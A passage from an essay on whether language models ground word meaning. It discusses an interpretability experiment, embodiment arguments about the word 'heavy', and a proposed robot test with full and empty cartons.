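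This experiment bears on perception, in the limited sense of using a signal from an object to tell what is there. Changing the object in the picture changed which words the network was likely to produce, through a pathway that researchers could find and block. The result answers Bender and Koller's complaint that nothing in training connects words to anything else, though Searle could still object that the man in the room has only received more signs. The networks were small, and the researchers found similar attention heads in the larger model LLaVA-1.5-7B but did not systematically switch them off.

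### What "heavy" means to someone who lifts

Photographs don't show how heavy things are. According to theories of grounded cognition, people understand a word partly by re-creating the experiences that go with it. On this view, "heavy" gets its meaning partly from the strain of lifting a suitcase and the pain when it lands on a foot. A model that has never lifted anything, and that faces no consequences from dropping things, would lack much of the word's meaning. In support, Chlapanis and colleagues cite brain studies in which words for actions engaged areas that control movement.

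A critic can reply that this activity might accompany understanding without being part of it. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* presents people blind from birth as a problem for the idea that thought needs mental images, because their concepts strongly resemble those of sighted people. People also understand words for things that nobody has felt, and Rhee gives electrons and black holes as examples. A reader can learn from text that heavy things sink into mud, bend shelves and need two people to carry them, and can work out that a loaded lorry shouldn't cross a weak bridge.

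Still, lifting teaches something that is hard to learn from reading. Someone who picks up a nearly empty milk carton, thinking it is full, jerks it into the air. Her arm was prepared for a particular weight, and the carton was lighter. That expectation resembles a belief because it represented the carton as heavy and guided what she did, but she could hardly have put it into words. A text-only model can explain why the carton flies up without having any such expectation. It seems to know what "heavy" means but to lack one of the ways people know that something is heavy.

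Acting alone doesn't fill this gap. A coding agent acts, and its mistakes have consequences, but it learns nothing about weight from them. Robots are a better test. Vision-language-action models, which control robots, take in camera images and an instruction such as "put the carton on the shelf" and produce motor commands.

Whether such a model is grounded depends largely on how it learns. If it only copies recordings of people steering a robot, it resembles the network Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine, which continues recordings of other people's lives. If it learns by trial and error and loses reward whenever it drops something, training can select inner states because they track weight, which is what their account of grounding requires. The robot would also need force sensors, since a camera can't show whether a carton is full or empty.

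In a simple experiment, researchers could give a robot two closed cartons that look the same, one full and one empty. The robot would lift each of them, and then the researchers would ask it which was heavier and tell it to stack them safely. If it adjusted its grip but guessed the answer, its arm control would have learned about weight, while its use of the word "heavy" would still depend on text. If it also answered and stacked correctly, the researchers could alter the inner state that recorded the weight and see whether the grip, the answer and the plan all changed together.
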